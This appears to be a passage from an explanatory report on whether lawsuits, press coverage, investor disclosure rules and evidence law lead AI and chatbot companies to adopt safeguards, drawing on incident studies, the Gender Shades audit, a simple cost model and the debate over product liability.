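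*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found a response much more often, largely because it counted more things as responses. The researchers gave another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and asked it to list what anyone had done about the problem. The model found at least one action in 6,893 articles, or 71 percent. It then gave each article up to five of 32 labels, and the researchers reviewed 300 results by hand.

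One category the researchers added, "avoidance and denial", covers companies that reject responsibility instead of changing anything, so a refusal to act counts as a way of managing the risk. For an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model's list included the removal of more than 50 channels, an apology, and YouTube's assurance that it acts quickly. The researchers also counted articles rather than incidents, so an incident that attracted 30 reports could count 30 times. Their 71 percent therefore measures how often news stories mention some response, and most of those responses could be statements rather than actions.

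Both studies describe what happened after an incident became public. Neither compares similar incidents with and without a lawsuit or press campaign, so they cannot show how many of the design changes were responses to that pressure.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe in their securities filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face liability if they mislead. These filings provide a record that doesn't depend on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used them to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

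The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk and whether it did so in its next filing.

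In 950 cases, or half, the company did not disclose the risk before or after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99, or 5 percent, only afterwards. In seven it dropped an earlier warning. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, under 2 percent. Even when a company had already warned of the risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or reworded it without adding anything about that risk.

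These figures measure disclosure rather than safety work. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did so again afterwards, so the researchers classed the incident as covered. The classification would have been the same whether Alphabet had retrained Gemini or done nothing.

Harm can also recur after a company has warned of it. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, many of which involved its driver-assistance features. Amazon had done so for only 8 of 150, but that is weak evidence of how hard its engineers worked on safety, because one injury or failure may be too small to matter to investors in a company of its size.

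The study also leaves out some of the most important chatbot companies, because privately owned firms do not file these reports. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but the study could not include OpenAI's own disclosures. Five listed companies accounted for 76 percent of the matched incidents. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly failed to disclose the risk that people would rely on their chatbots too much or use them unsafely.

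In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test by checking whether a company mentioned the incident itself in the following 12 months. They matched 307 incidents to 21 listed companies and graded each by the most specific disclosure they could find. Companies identified the incident in four cases, or 1.3 percent, and mentioned a related legal consequence in three more. In 278 cases, they wrote only in general terms about the technology or the type of harm. To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific mention and found none.

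The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large sums or formal legal proceedings. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose severe incidents than minor ones, but with only seven disclosures the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

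Chincholikar and Chawla searched three types of filing but not company blogs, so they would have missed safeguards announced only on a company's website. Their results resemble those of Allmendinger and colleagues, but the two studies drew on some of the same incidents and companies, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Chance cannot explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times, companies appeared to have warned in advance of 29 percent of the harms to society, compared with 1 percent in the real data.

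The researchers argue that a company tells investors about a harm when someone can make the company pay for it. No individual can easily sue over damage to public debate. But the families suing chatbot companies have identifiable injuries and are asking for damages, so the theory predicts that companies will tell investors about these cases. Telling investors about a harm doesn't necessarily lead a company to make its product safer.

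The share of incidents whose risk never appeared in a filing fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies began disclosing many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. New European rules followed, with the EU's Digital Services Act beginning to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and its AI Act entering into force a year later. Allmendinger and colleagues think the simultaneous disclosures point to a shared cause rather than any one law, though their data cannot separate the two. Anyone who counts company safeguards before and after a new law faces the same difficulty, because public concern can produce both the law and the safeguards.

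### Why organisations abandon algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how pressure works by studying 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm, 24 of which had succeeded. The algorithms included chatbots, hiring tools, facial recognition and formulas for public benefits. The researchers built a timeline of each campaign from news articles, court documents and social media posts, then looked for common steps and for differences between quick and slow cases.

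Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organisation responsible chose to stop, not because a court or law forced it to. That choice often came after publicity. Oregon's human services department decided to end a four-year pilot that predicted child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story, which had also led a US senator to ask about racial bias. By then, families had been subject to the algorithm for much longer than those two weeks.

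Owners were also more likely to respond promptly when many people saw the criticism. Some users with darker skin had noticed that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for them, but the company did not respond until a tweet about the problem went viral. When a complaint ended in a private conversation, the owner was less likely to fix the problem or drop the system.

One of the 40 cases resembles the disputes over ChatGPT and Character.AI. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a wellness chatbot called Tessa. When a user posted that Tessa had given her harmful advice, the charity's vice president of communications accused her of lying. After other users objected, the vice president withdrew the accusation, and the charity abandoned the chatbot.

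Every system that a court or government agency ended under existing law took considerably longer to end than the others, in some cases several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement. But a company can respond to a lawsuit long before a court could order it to change anything. Character.AI announced changes on the day Garcia sued.

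Johnson and colleagues picked cases that covered a range of fields and had plenty of public documents, so their 24 successes don't show that 60 percent of such campaigns succeed. An organisation that quietly dropped an algorithm after one internal complaint would have left too little evidence to be included. Leaving out such cases probably makes publicity look more necessary than it is.

They also defined success generously. They counted PredPol, software that police used to predict crime, as abandoned because some cities dropped it, even though dozens had contracts with the company. They listed Idaho's Medicaid formula as ended by courts, although Pi and colleagues described its replacement as unfinished.

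The owners' motives are uncertain too, because few explained publicly why they had stopped. The researchers suspect that shareholders or poor financial prospects sometimes influenced the decision.

Two of the study's findings suggest that chatbot companies are likely to respond relatively quickly. Consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them, and stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than software on which other processes depended. But Tessa was a charity's side project, whereas ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product, so OpenAI has much more to lose by withdrawing it. The study is therefore a better guide to when a company will drop a feature or an old model than to when it will give up a whole service.

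### Error rates before and after a public audit

The best evidence that publicity can change a product comes from facial analysis, because researchers ran the same test before and after the publicity. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The audit, *Gender Shades*, was published in February 2018 and named the companies.

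A follow-up in August 2018 repeated the test. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The companies had not received the test photographs, so they could not have produced these gains just by training on them, and the improvement was real, at least for this task. In the same month, Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 percent. The original audit had not covered either company.

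This comes close to the comparison between a sued company and its rivals that would help settle the question about chatbots, but it lacks earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos. Without those scores, nobody can tell how much the two had improved over the same 15 months, or how much the three audited companies would have improved anyway. Still, the audited companies' gaps shrank so much in so short a time that the audit very likely contributed.

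IBM responded to criticism that it knew would soon be public, as Meta did when Reuters sent it questions. The auditors sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported them. IBM had a new version ready in time for the auditors to present IBM's results alongside their own, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

Companies made more progress on some tasks than on others. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a later test on a different set of photographs, done after researchers had publicly audited Amazon as well. When the systems guessed whether a face was male or female, the gap in accuracy between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Clarifai, another company in the test, had a gap of 19.1 points. But the audited companies still had large gaps on other tasks, which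 suggests that they may have fixed only what the auditors publicised.

Chatbot companies could respond in the same narrow way. After a lawsuit about suicide, a company might improve its chatbot's answers to obvious mentions of self-harm but neglect eating disorders or delusions. Another reason the facial analysis results apply less well to chatbots is that each photograph had an agreed correct label, so those companies knew exactly what to improve and anyone could check their progress. Even clinicians often disagree about the best reply to a person in distress, and a harmful conversation with a chatbot may develop over weeks. A public audit could still put pressure on chatbot companies, but they would have more trouble telling whether they had fixed the problem, and could more easily claim success.

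### Mines, data breaches and recalls

Mandatory disclosure appears to have made mining safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Hans Christensen and three co-authors (2017), who found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This supports the case for chatbot companies publishing more, but the mine operators had to disclose their actual records, whereas technology companies mostly give investors general warnings about AI. A closer equivalent would be for chatbot companies to report regularly how many users they had identified as being in crisis and how they responded.

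A chatbot company would find such a count harder to produce than a mine would. A mining injury usually happens to a known worker at a known place, but a chatbot company may never learn what a user did after closing the app, and people can dispute whether the conversation contributed. Chincholikar and Chawla point out that there is often no count of the people an AI system has affected, and that several companies may share responsibility for the system. They also note that in other dangerous industries, the number of recorded incidents depends partly on the incentives to report them. If publishing a high number hurts a chatbot company, the company may look less carefully for users in distress, and the number would then fall even though users were no safer.

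According to Allmendinger and colleagues, earlier researchers found that companies' warnings about cybersecurity were associated with later breaches, so the warnings contained some real information. The association weakened after American regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to warn of cyberattacks regardless of their actual exposure. Warnings about chatbots could also become less informative if the rules required companies only to describe possible harms.

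Listed companies must now report serious cybersecurity incidents to investors on a specific form, and states have their own rules about notifying people. Chincholikar and Chawla consider this the closest parallel to AI incidents, but they note that a breach is easier to define. Someone has either gained access to the data or not, while there is no comparably clear moment when a chatbot's sympathy becomes harmful.

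Vehicle recalls are a closer parallel to chatbot safeguards because they change the product itself. After an accident in October 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and removed a driving mode called "Assertive" after regulators raised concerns. OpenAI can likewise change ChatGPT for everyone at once because it runs the model on computers it controls.

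A recall, however, leaves a public record. Cruise had to submit a report to the US road safety regulator identifying the faulty system, and reports like this let researchers count recalls and compare manufacturers. A chatbot company can adjust a prompt or a classifier overnight without leaving any such record, so researchers would have to find these fixes before they could study whether companies learn more from the ones they chose or the ones a regulator demanded.

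Allmendinger and colleagues mention three safety changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than disclosure to investors. One is the Cruise recall. Another came in November 2021, when Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois. The third came in April 2023, when Snap described new safeguards for My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat.

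My AI is the most relevant of the three cases to other chatbots, and it shows that outside pressure was already prompting chatbot companies to make changes well before the Garcia and Raine suits. But the researchers cited these cases as examples and did not count how often similar pressure failed. Facebook could also drop face recognition and remain a social network, but a companion chatbot that stopped having open-ended conversations would lose most of what its users come for.

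## Why a company would wait: costs, metrics and liability law

A company can know that its product hurts people, have a fix ready and still save money by waiting. How much it saves depends on what the fix costs, how likely the company is to be held responsible, and which rules a court would apply.

### A model of the decision

In a simple model, a company adopts a safeguard when the monthly cost is lower than the loss it can expect to avoid:

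c < p × r × L

The cost, c, includes any revenue the company gives up. The chance that harm to users leads to a costly claim or scandal in a given month is p, and L is what the company would lose if that happened. The safeguard removes a share, r, of that risk.

A hypothetical safeguard costs $2 million a month and would halve the risk of a $100 million loss. If p, the monthly chance of that loss without the safeguard, is 1 percent, the company can expect to save 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $500,000 a month, so it waits. If a lawsuit raises p to 10 percent, the expected saving rises to $5 million a month and the company acts. The safeguard breaks even when p is 4 percent.

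A lawsuit makes the company more likely to pay for harm its chatbot causes, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. One suit makes others more likely because families recognise their own experience in it, lawyers can reuse its arguments, and reporters start looking for similar cases. A new safeguard cannot undo the injury behind the first suit, so its legal value lies in preventing later suits.

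The model counts harm to users only when it costs the company money. Suppose the chatbot seriously injures 50 people a month, the safeguard would spare 25 of them, and a court would value each injury at $1 million. The safeguard would prevent $25 million of harm for $2 million. But with p at 1 percent, the company would save only $500,000, so it would still wait.

Many injuries never become claims. Someone who grows more isolated over a year of talking to a chatbot may not blame the chatbot, and few lawyers would take the case. Relatives of a person who has died may never see the conversations. Some users may also have accepted a contract that limits the company's liability. According to a Texas mother, Character.AI said her contract limited its liability to $100.

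Under this model, a company can also be too cautious. One shocking case may cause a scandal out of proportion to the number of people at risk, and the company may then spend heavily on a rare danger while neglecting a common one.

Another weakness is that r measures the reduction in claims and scandals, which may differ from the reduction in harm. In an invented example, p is 10 percent and the company can afford only one of two safeguards.

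| | Crisis banner | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| Reduction in risk of a claim or scandal | 30% | 40% |
| Reduction in harm to users | 5% | 40% |
| Expected saving to the company | $3 million | $4 million |
| Saving minus cost | $2.5 million | $1 million |

The company would choose the banner, although retraining would prevent eight times as much harm.

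The model also implies that a company will drop a safeguard once public attention fades and p falls below 4 percent. But dropping it could raise p, because a later plaintiff could show that the company knew how to reduce the risk and stopped doing so. That danger is greater for parental controls, whose removal families would notice, than for a classifier's threshold, which nobody outside the company can see.

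### Metrics, managers and rivals

Real companies do not know p or r precisely, and their employees disagree. A company can measure a safeguard's cost much more easily than its benefit. Suppose half of a chatbot's users return each day, and the company tests a safeguard on a million users while another million use the old version. If the safeguard lowers the return rate by 0.2 percentage points, the test will probably detect the drop.

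Suppose the same safeguard reduces the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent to 0.063 percent. The test group would contain about 630 such people instead of 700, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. Any reduction in deaths would be far too small to detect. The company would see even the difference in these signs only if it were looking for distress, which OpenAI did not begin to do until 2025.

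A manager can show lost users on a chart, while a colleague defending the safeguard can only estimate how many people it helped. Testers of OpenAI's "HH" release similarly had only their impressions to weigh against its usage figures.

The person who decides on a safeguard may also count only part of the expected loss. A safeguard can hurt a product leader's results this quarter, while a lawsuit may arrive after that leader has changed jobs. When p is 10 percent, a leader who gives the expected loss a quarter of its full weight would see a benefit of only $1.25 million and would reject a $2 million safeguard that was good for the company. A lawsuit brings in the chief executive and the company's lawyers, who have more reason to count the whole loss. Outside pressure can therefore change a decision by changing who makes it, even if everyone already knew the risk. This would not apply to Meta's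 rejected parental controls if, as employees wrote, the chief executive made that decision himself.

Competition raises the cost of acting alone. Suppose running the safeguard costs $500,000 of the $2 million, and the rest is revenue lost when users leave for a less restricted chatbot. If every rival adopted the same safeguard, those users would have no less restricted chatbot to switch to, the cost would fall to $500,000, and the company would break even with p at only 1 percent. The saving would be smaller if some users responded by spending less time with chatbots. Still, many lawsuits across the industry can make a safeguard both cheaper and more valuable for each company.

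Safeguards sometimes help sales. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, made it easier to offer adult content. Parents and schools may also prefer a product with good controls, so a company with such customers has a reason to add them before anyone sues.

Research on protest supports the idea that companies respond to visibility. In a 2008 study of boycotts of American companies, the sociologist Brayden King found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received more media coverage. But a company can concede without solving the underlying problem. In 1992, Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, showed how employers had responded to vague civil rights laws by creating special offices and written policies, which demonstrated attention to the law whether or not hiring changed. Pi and colleagues describe something similar in disputes over AI, which they call "strategic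 concession and delay".

Chatbot companies also face vague demands, such as to protect teenagers or take mental health seriously. They can respond quickly and publicly by forming an advisory council or publishing advice for parents. Experts hired for appearances may go on to argue for real changes. But a company that wanted only the appearance would choose measures that outsiders could easily see but would have trouble testing.

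### What a jury can hear about a later fix

A company facing a lawsuit might worry that fixing its product will look like a confession. American courts have long had a rule to reduce that worry. If a company makes a change after an injury, and the change would have made the injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the injured person from using it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Lawyers call such a change a subsequent remedial measure.

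The official notes in Justia's *Rule 407* give two reasons for this. The more important is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. The other is that a later improvement proves little about earlier fault. On this second point, the notes cite an English judge who said in 1869 that the world may get wiser as it gets older, but that does not prove it was foolish before.

The protection has exceptions. If a company tells the jury that a safeguard was not feasible, plaintiffs can show that the company later introduced it. The company can usually avoid this by conceding that the safeguard was possible. Plaintiffs can also use a later fix to challenge a witness's truthfulness.

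California has a similar rule, but its courts apply it more narrowly. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025), excludes later precautions as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" but does not mention defective products. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful, so courts had to decide whether section 1151 covered those claims.

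In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed a jury to hear about a manufacturer's later fix. Darrell Ault was seriously injured in 1964 when the vehicle he was riding in fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer replaced with a stronger iron one three years later. The jury heard about the change and awarded him $700,000. The court upheld the award, reasoning that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk countless further suits and bad publicity, just to keep evidence of a fix from one jury.

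Justice William Clark disagreed. He argued that a company might change a product out of decency or to save money, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model without admitting to hundreds of defects. His argument applies even more strongly to chatbots, which companies can change every week.

Other courts have agreed with Clark. According to comments published by the Minnesota Legislature, the state's courts rejected *Ault*. A 1997 amendment also extended the federal rule to claims about defective products. Whether a jury hears about a new safeguard can therefore depend on where a family sues.

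The Raines are suing in California, partly over defective design. If *Ault* applies to ChatGPT, they could tell the jury that OpenAI introduced parental controls about five months after their son died. Whether it applies depends partly on whether the court treats a chatbot as a product. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Garcia case allowed product liability claims that concerned the design of Character.AI's app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A California court does not have to follow her ruling.

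OpenAI announced the controls on the day the Raines sued, despite *Ault*, which suggests that fear of the evidence rule did not delay the company much. The California court had predicted that large manufacturers would behave this way.

The rules may have more influence on how companies explain their changes. OpenAI wrote that its work was "already underway", and Character.AI's chief executive said that ending open-ended chat for minors continued existing policy. Both statements may be true. But a company that credited a lawsuit for a change would give the plaintiffs a statement to quote, and Rule 407 protects remedial measures more clearly than what a company writes about them.

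An honest investigation is riskier than a fix. *"Remedial Measures" Defined*, a treatise section on the rule, explains that courts generally do not count reviews and studies carried out after an accident as remedial measures. So a jury might never hear about a fix but still read the report that recommended it. In Texas, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Rules of Evidence also lets a plaintiff use a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect to prove that the defect existed. A company that thinks only about the next trial would do best to fix its chatbot quickly and explain little, which leaves researchers and rivals with less to learn from.

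The federal rule also protects only changes made after the injury in question. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's death but before 2026, so the rule would not protect them in a lawsuit over an injury suffered in 2026. The injured user could cite the controls as proof that OpenAI knew about the danger, and OpenAI could cite them as proof that it took care.

### Internal warnings and punitive damages

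A company's knowledge of a problem can matter more in a lawsuit than the fixes it made. Plaintiffs use discovery to look for warnings from the company's staff, and those warnings can help prove the claim and increase the damages.

California allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Under the state's Civil Code, malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. A corporation generally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. A safety memo that an executive read and rejected is therefore much more dangerous to the company than one that only a junior researcher saw.

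Ford learned this with its Pinto car. Its crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but its managers went ahead without making inexpensive fixes. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was badly burned. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the lower sum in 1981.

In the model, a rejected warning increases L. Suppose a family would receive $10 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed compensation by more than a single-digit multiple. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would bring the total to $100 million. If p is 10 percent, a safeguard that costs $2 million and halves the risk would save the company $500,000 a month without the warning on file and $5 million with it, so the company would wait only if there were no warning on file.

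The risk that a jury will see ignored warnings should encourage executives to act on them as soon as they receive them. But that risk is remote until someone sues and obtains the documents, and a settlement can end the case before a jury sees them. When a lawsuit reaches discovery, the company's lawyers read the old warnings first, and they may press for a safeguard months before the public learns about those warnings.

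### Whether liability discourages research

If written warnings increase damages, a company might prefer not to look for problems. The model shows when that would make financial sense.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that p is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is 1.9 percent, below the break-even point of 4 percent, so the company waits. A study could reveal the true figure. If p turned out to be 10 percent, the company would adopt the safeguard and gain $3 million a month after costs. That result has a 10 percent chance, so the study is worth about $300,000 a month.

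Now suppose the study finds the lower risk and the company does nothing. If someone later sues, the report could look like proof that the company knew of the danger and accepted it. Say this adds $50 million to the damages. At a risk of 1 percent a month, the expected cost is $500,000, or $450,000 after allowing for the 90 percent chance that the study finds the lower risk. The study now costs more than it saves, so the company is better off not running it. The opposite would be true if a jury treated the report as a sign of care.

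The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from social media. In 2023 the District of Columbia sued Meta under the District's consumer protection law, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In October 2025 the District's Superior Court ordered Meta to hand over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from its lawyers.

Two of the documents described advice to remove the parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers saw. The researchers wrote all four between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits.

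Lawyers' advice is normally confidential, but a court can order its release if the client sought it to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe Meta had done so, but did not decide whether it had. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

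In January 2026, two California courts read the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber filed with another business group to support Meta, describes their rulings. A federal judge found that the versions of the research that predated the advice still existed. A Los Angeles judge held that advice on what to study, how to describe the results and whether to publish them stays confidential as long as nobody destroys evidence or hides it from a court.

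In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused to intervene, finding no "clear and indisputable error" by Williams, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports. That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal does not show that the appeals judges would have ruled as she did. The following month, a federal judge decided that Meta could not use confidentiality to broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, and she questioned whether his research was relevant to the case, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

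The courts were deciding whether the advice was confidential, but whether it shaped the research matters more to users. In the Washington court, Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate. A company can lawfully decide not to run a study, and then nobody learns what it would have found.

In its own brief, the Chamber argues that lawyers routinely warn employees about creating documents that opponents could use, which suggests that this caution is common. The brief cites a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Much of that advice is sensible, such as asking employees to separate opinion from fact. But a researcher who often hears that written conclusions are dangerous may stop writing them down, leaving a colleague who argues for a safeguard with less evidence to show managers.

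Liability can also encourage research. A company can be found negligent for not knowing about a danger that a reasonable company would have known about. In California, a manufacturer can also be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that science could have revealed at the time. Two months after the Raines sued, with more suits likely, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. It released them alongside a better model, which let it present the problem and a remedy together.

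That difference probably explains much of the conflicting evidence. Liability gives a company a reason to study a problem it intends to fix, but makes it risky to study one it expects to leave alone. Lawyers have the most reason to object to research that might show a popular feature is harmful, which is also the research whose results would benefit users most.

### The argument over product liability

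All this assumes that the threat of lawsuits makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that it adds much, because sellers already have other reasons to avoid hurting their customers. Buyers shun products they think are dangerous, and regulators set safety standards. Polinsky and Shavell expect lawsuits to add little safety for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those closely.

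They cite studies of three industries. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accident rates fell no faster than before. Manufacturers of a childhood vaccine faced an average of two suits a year at the end of the 1970s and 217 in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine stayed the same. For cars, the policy researcher John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988.

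Graham also studied five specific vehicle safety problems, including the Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that reputation and regulators would eventually have produced all of the improvements without liability, but he thought liability had made some of them happen sooner. An earlier safeguard could matter a great deal to a teenager using a chatbot this year.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar victims receive. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds that courts may judge the unfamiliar risks of new products more harshly than those of old ones, which could discourage new products that are safer overall. A company worried about lawsuits might, for instance, have its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness, even though some lonely users would benefit from talking.

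Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few studies with crude data cannot justify abandoning a whole body of law. They consider aircraft and vaccines unusual because an aircraft maker has to prevent crashes to sell anything, and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs. They cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies and found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. But the executives often could not tell what the courts wanted from them.

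Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. They doubt that anyone can separate the effects of lawsuits, news coverage and regulation, because a suit may uncover facts that reporters and officials then use. This happened at Meta, whose messages about parental controls became public through New Mexico's suit.

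In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell deny that they want to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They say that whether liability is justified depends on the product. They also note that their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents, and never weigh its costs. Goldberg and Zipursky also argue for keeping it because people injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker to account, a point that evidence about accident rates cannot settle.

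If the value of product liability depends on the product, Polinsky and Shavell's sceptical case fits chatbots badly. Chatbots are widely sold and, as Polinsky and Shavell would expect, reporters watch them closely. But no American agency approves chatbots before release the way aviation officials approve aircraft. Market pressure can also make chatbots less safe, because users may enjoy the flattery that harms some of them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that buyers may misjudge a product whose harm is infrequent, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A mental health crisis that develops over weeks of conversation can be all three.

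They also consider liability more useful when a product hurts people who never bought it, since those people cannot punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. Most of the victims at Tumbler Ridge were in that position, as were the relatives whom a 17-year-old in Massachusetts is accused of murdering.

Polinsky and Shavell use a lawnmower to show when liability could work. A shield might stop the blades from throwing stones, but manufacturers will not fit one if neither buyers nor regulators appreciate it. The prospect of a lawsuit might persuade them. Chatbot safeguards can also go unappreciated, but Polinsky and Shavell warn that a court may fail to understand a safeguard's benefit too. Judging a chatbot's reply to someone in distress is harder than judging a lawnmower shield, so lawsuits may push companies towards measures that jurors find easy to understand.

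### The defence of reacting

Companies can reasonably respond that nobody can foresee every harm. OpenAI has argued since at least 2023 that learning from real-world use is essential to making AI safer, and calls this approach iterative deployment.

The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a trial of 981 people, the size of OpenAI's month-long study, has about a 50 percent chance of including none of them. A trial would need about 4,300 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and a single case could not show whether the chatbot had caused the problem. Some harms also depend on how people use a product over months, which testers cannot easily imitate.

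Acting early also has drawbacks. Strict age checks require adults to hand over personal information, and a low threshold for calling the police exposes many harmless people to investigation. If a company adopts such measures before it knows how common a danger is, it may hurt more people than it helps. A responsible company should change its safeguards promptly when new evidence arrives, and critics who treat every fix as an admission of guilt give companies a reason to delay the next one.

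But this defence has limits. A company would need about 34,000 people using a new model and the same number using the old one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the new model had doubled the rate of such signs from 0.07 to 0.14 percent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, so a trial involving one user in 10,000 would have been large enough. OpenAI already ran A/B tests to see whether people came back. If it had measured distress in a test of that size, it could have detected a serious deterioration before releasing the model to everyone else, although a short test would still miss harm that took months to appear.

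The defence that a company was learning from experience fails when the company already had the evidence. One check is to compare how long it took to act after its staff raised the problem with how long it took after the public did. Meta announced parental controls about 19 months after employees wrote that they had pushed for them, but only 64 days after the Reuters report. Learning from experience cannot explain most of that delay. OpenAI looks better by this measure because it decided to withdraw its April update only a few days after launch.

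Companies can also learn from one another's failures. Megan Garcia's complaint against Character.AI became public in October 2024, and OpenAI launched parental controls 11 months later. ChatGPT was a general assistant, so OpenAI had some reason to think its users behaved differently from Character.AI's, but it could have checked by searching a sample of teenagers' conversations.

Finally, the defence is weaker when the harm is permanent. A company that learns its chatbot has an annoying tone can correct it and apologise, but when it learns from people's deaths, the correction comes too late to help them. They did not agree to take part in an experiment, and some were children. In these cases, it makes sense to begin with restrictions that are easy to relax. Microsoft, for example, began to loosen its limits on Bing conversations four days after imposing them.

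## Whether the safeguards worked and lasted

A safeguard can improve a chatbot's replies without protecting anyone, either because the people at risk never turn it on or because the better replies don't change what happens to them. Companies and outside testers have published many results on replies, far fewer on how many families use the controls, and very few on harm to people.

### OpenAI's tests of its October 2025 model

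On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported that in sensitive conversations its updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that did not fully comply with the company's own guidelines. OpenAI estimated the change in real conversations, used automated graders to score the model on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each of three areas, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies.

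| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Compliance on difficult cases, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliance on difficult cases, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
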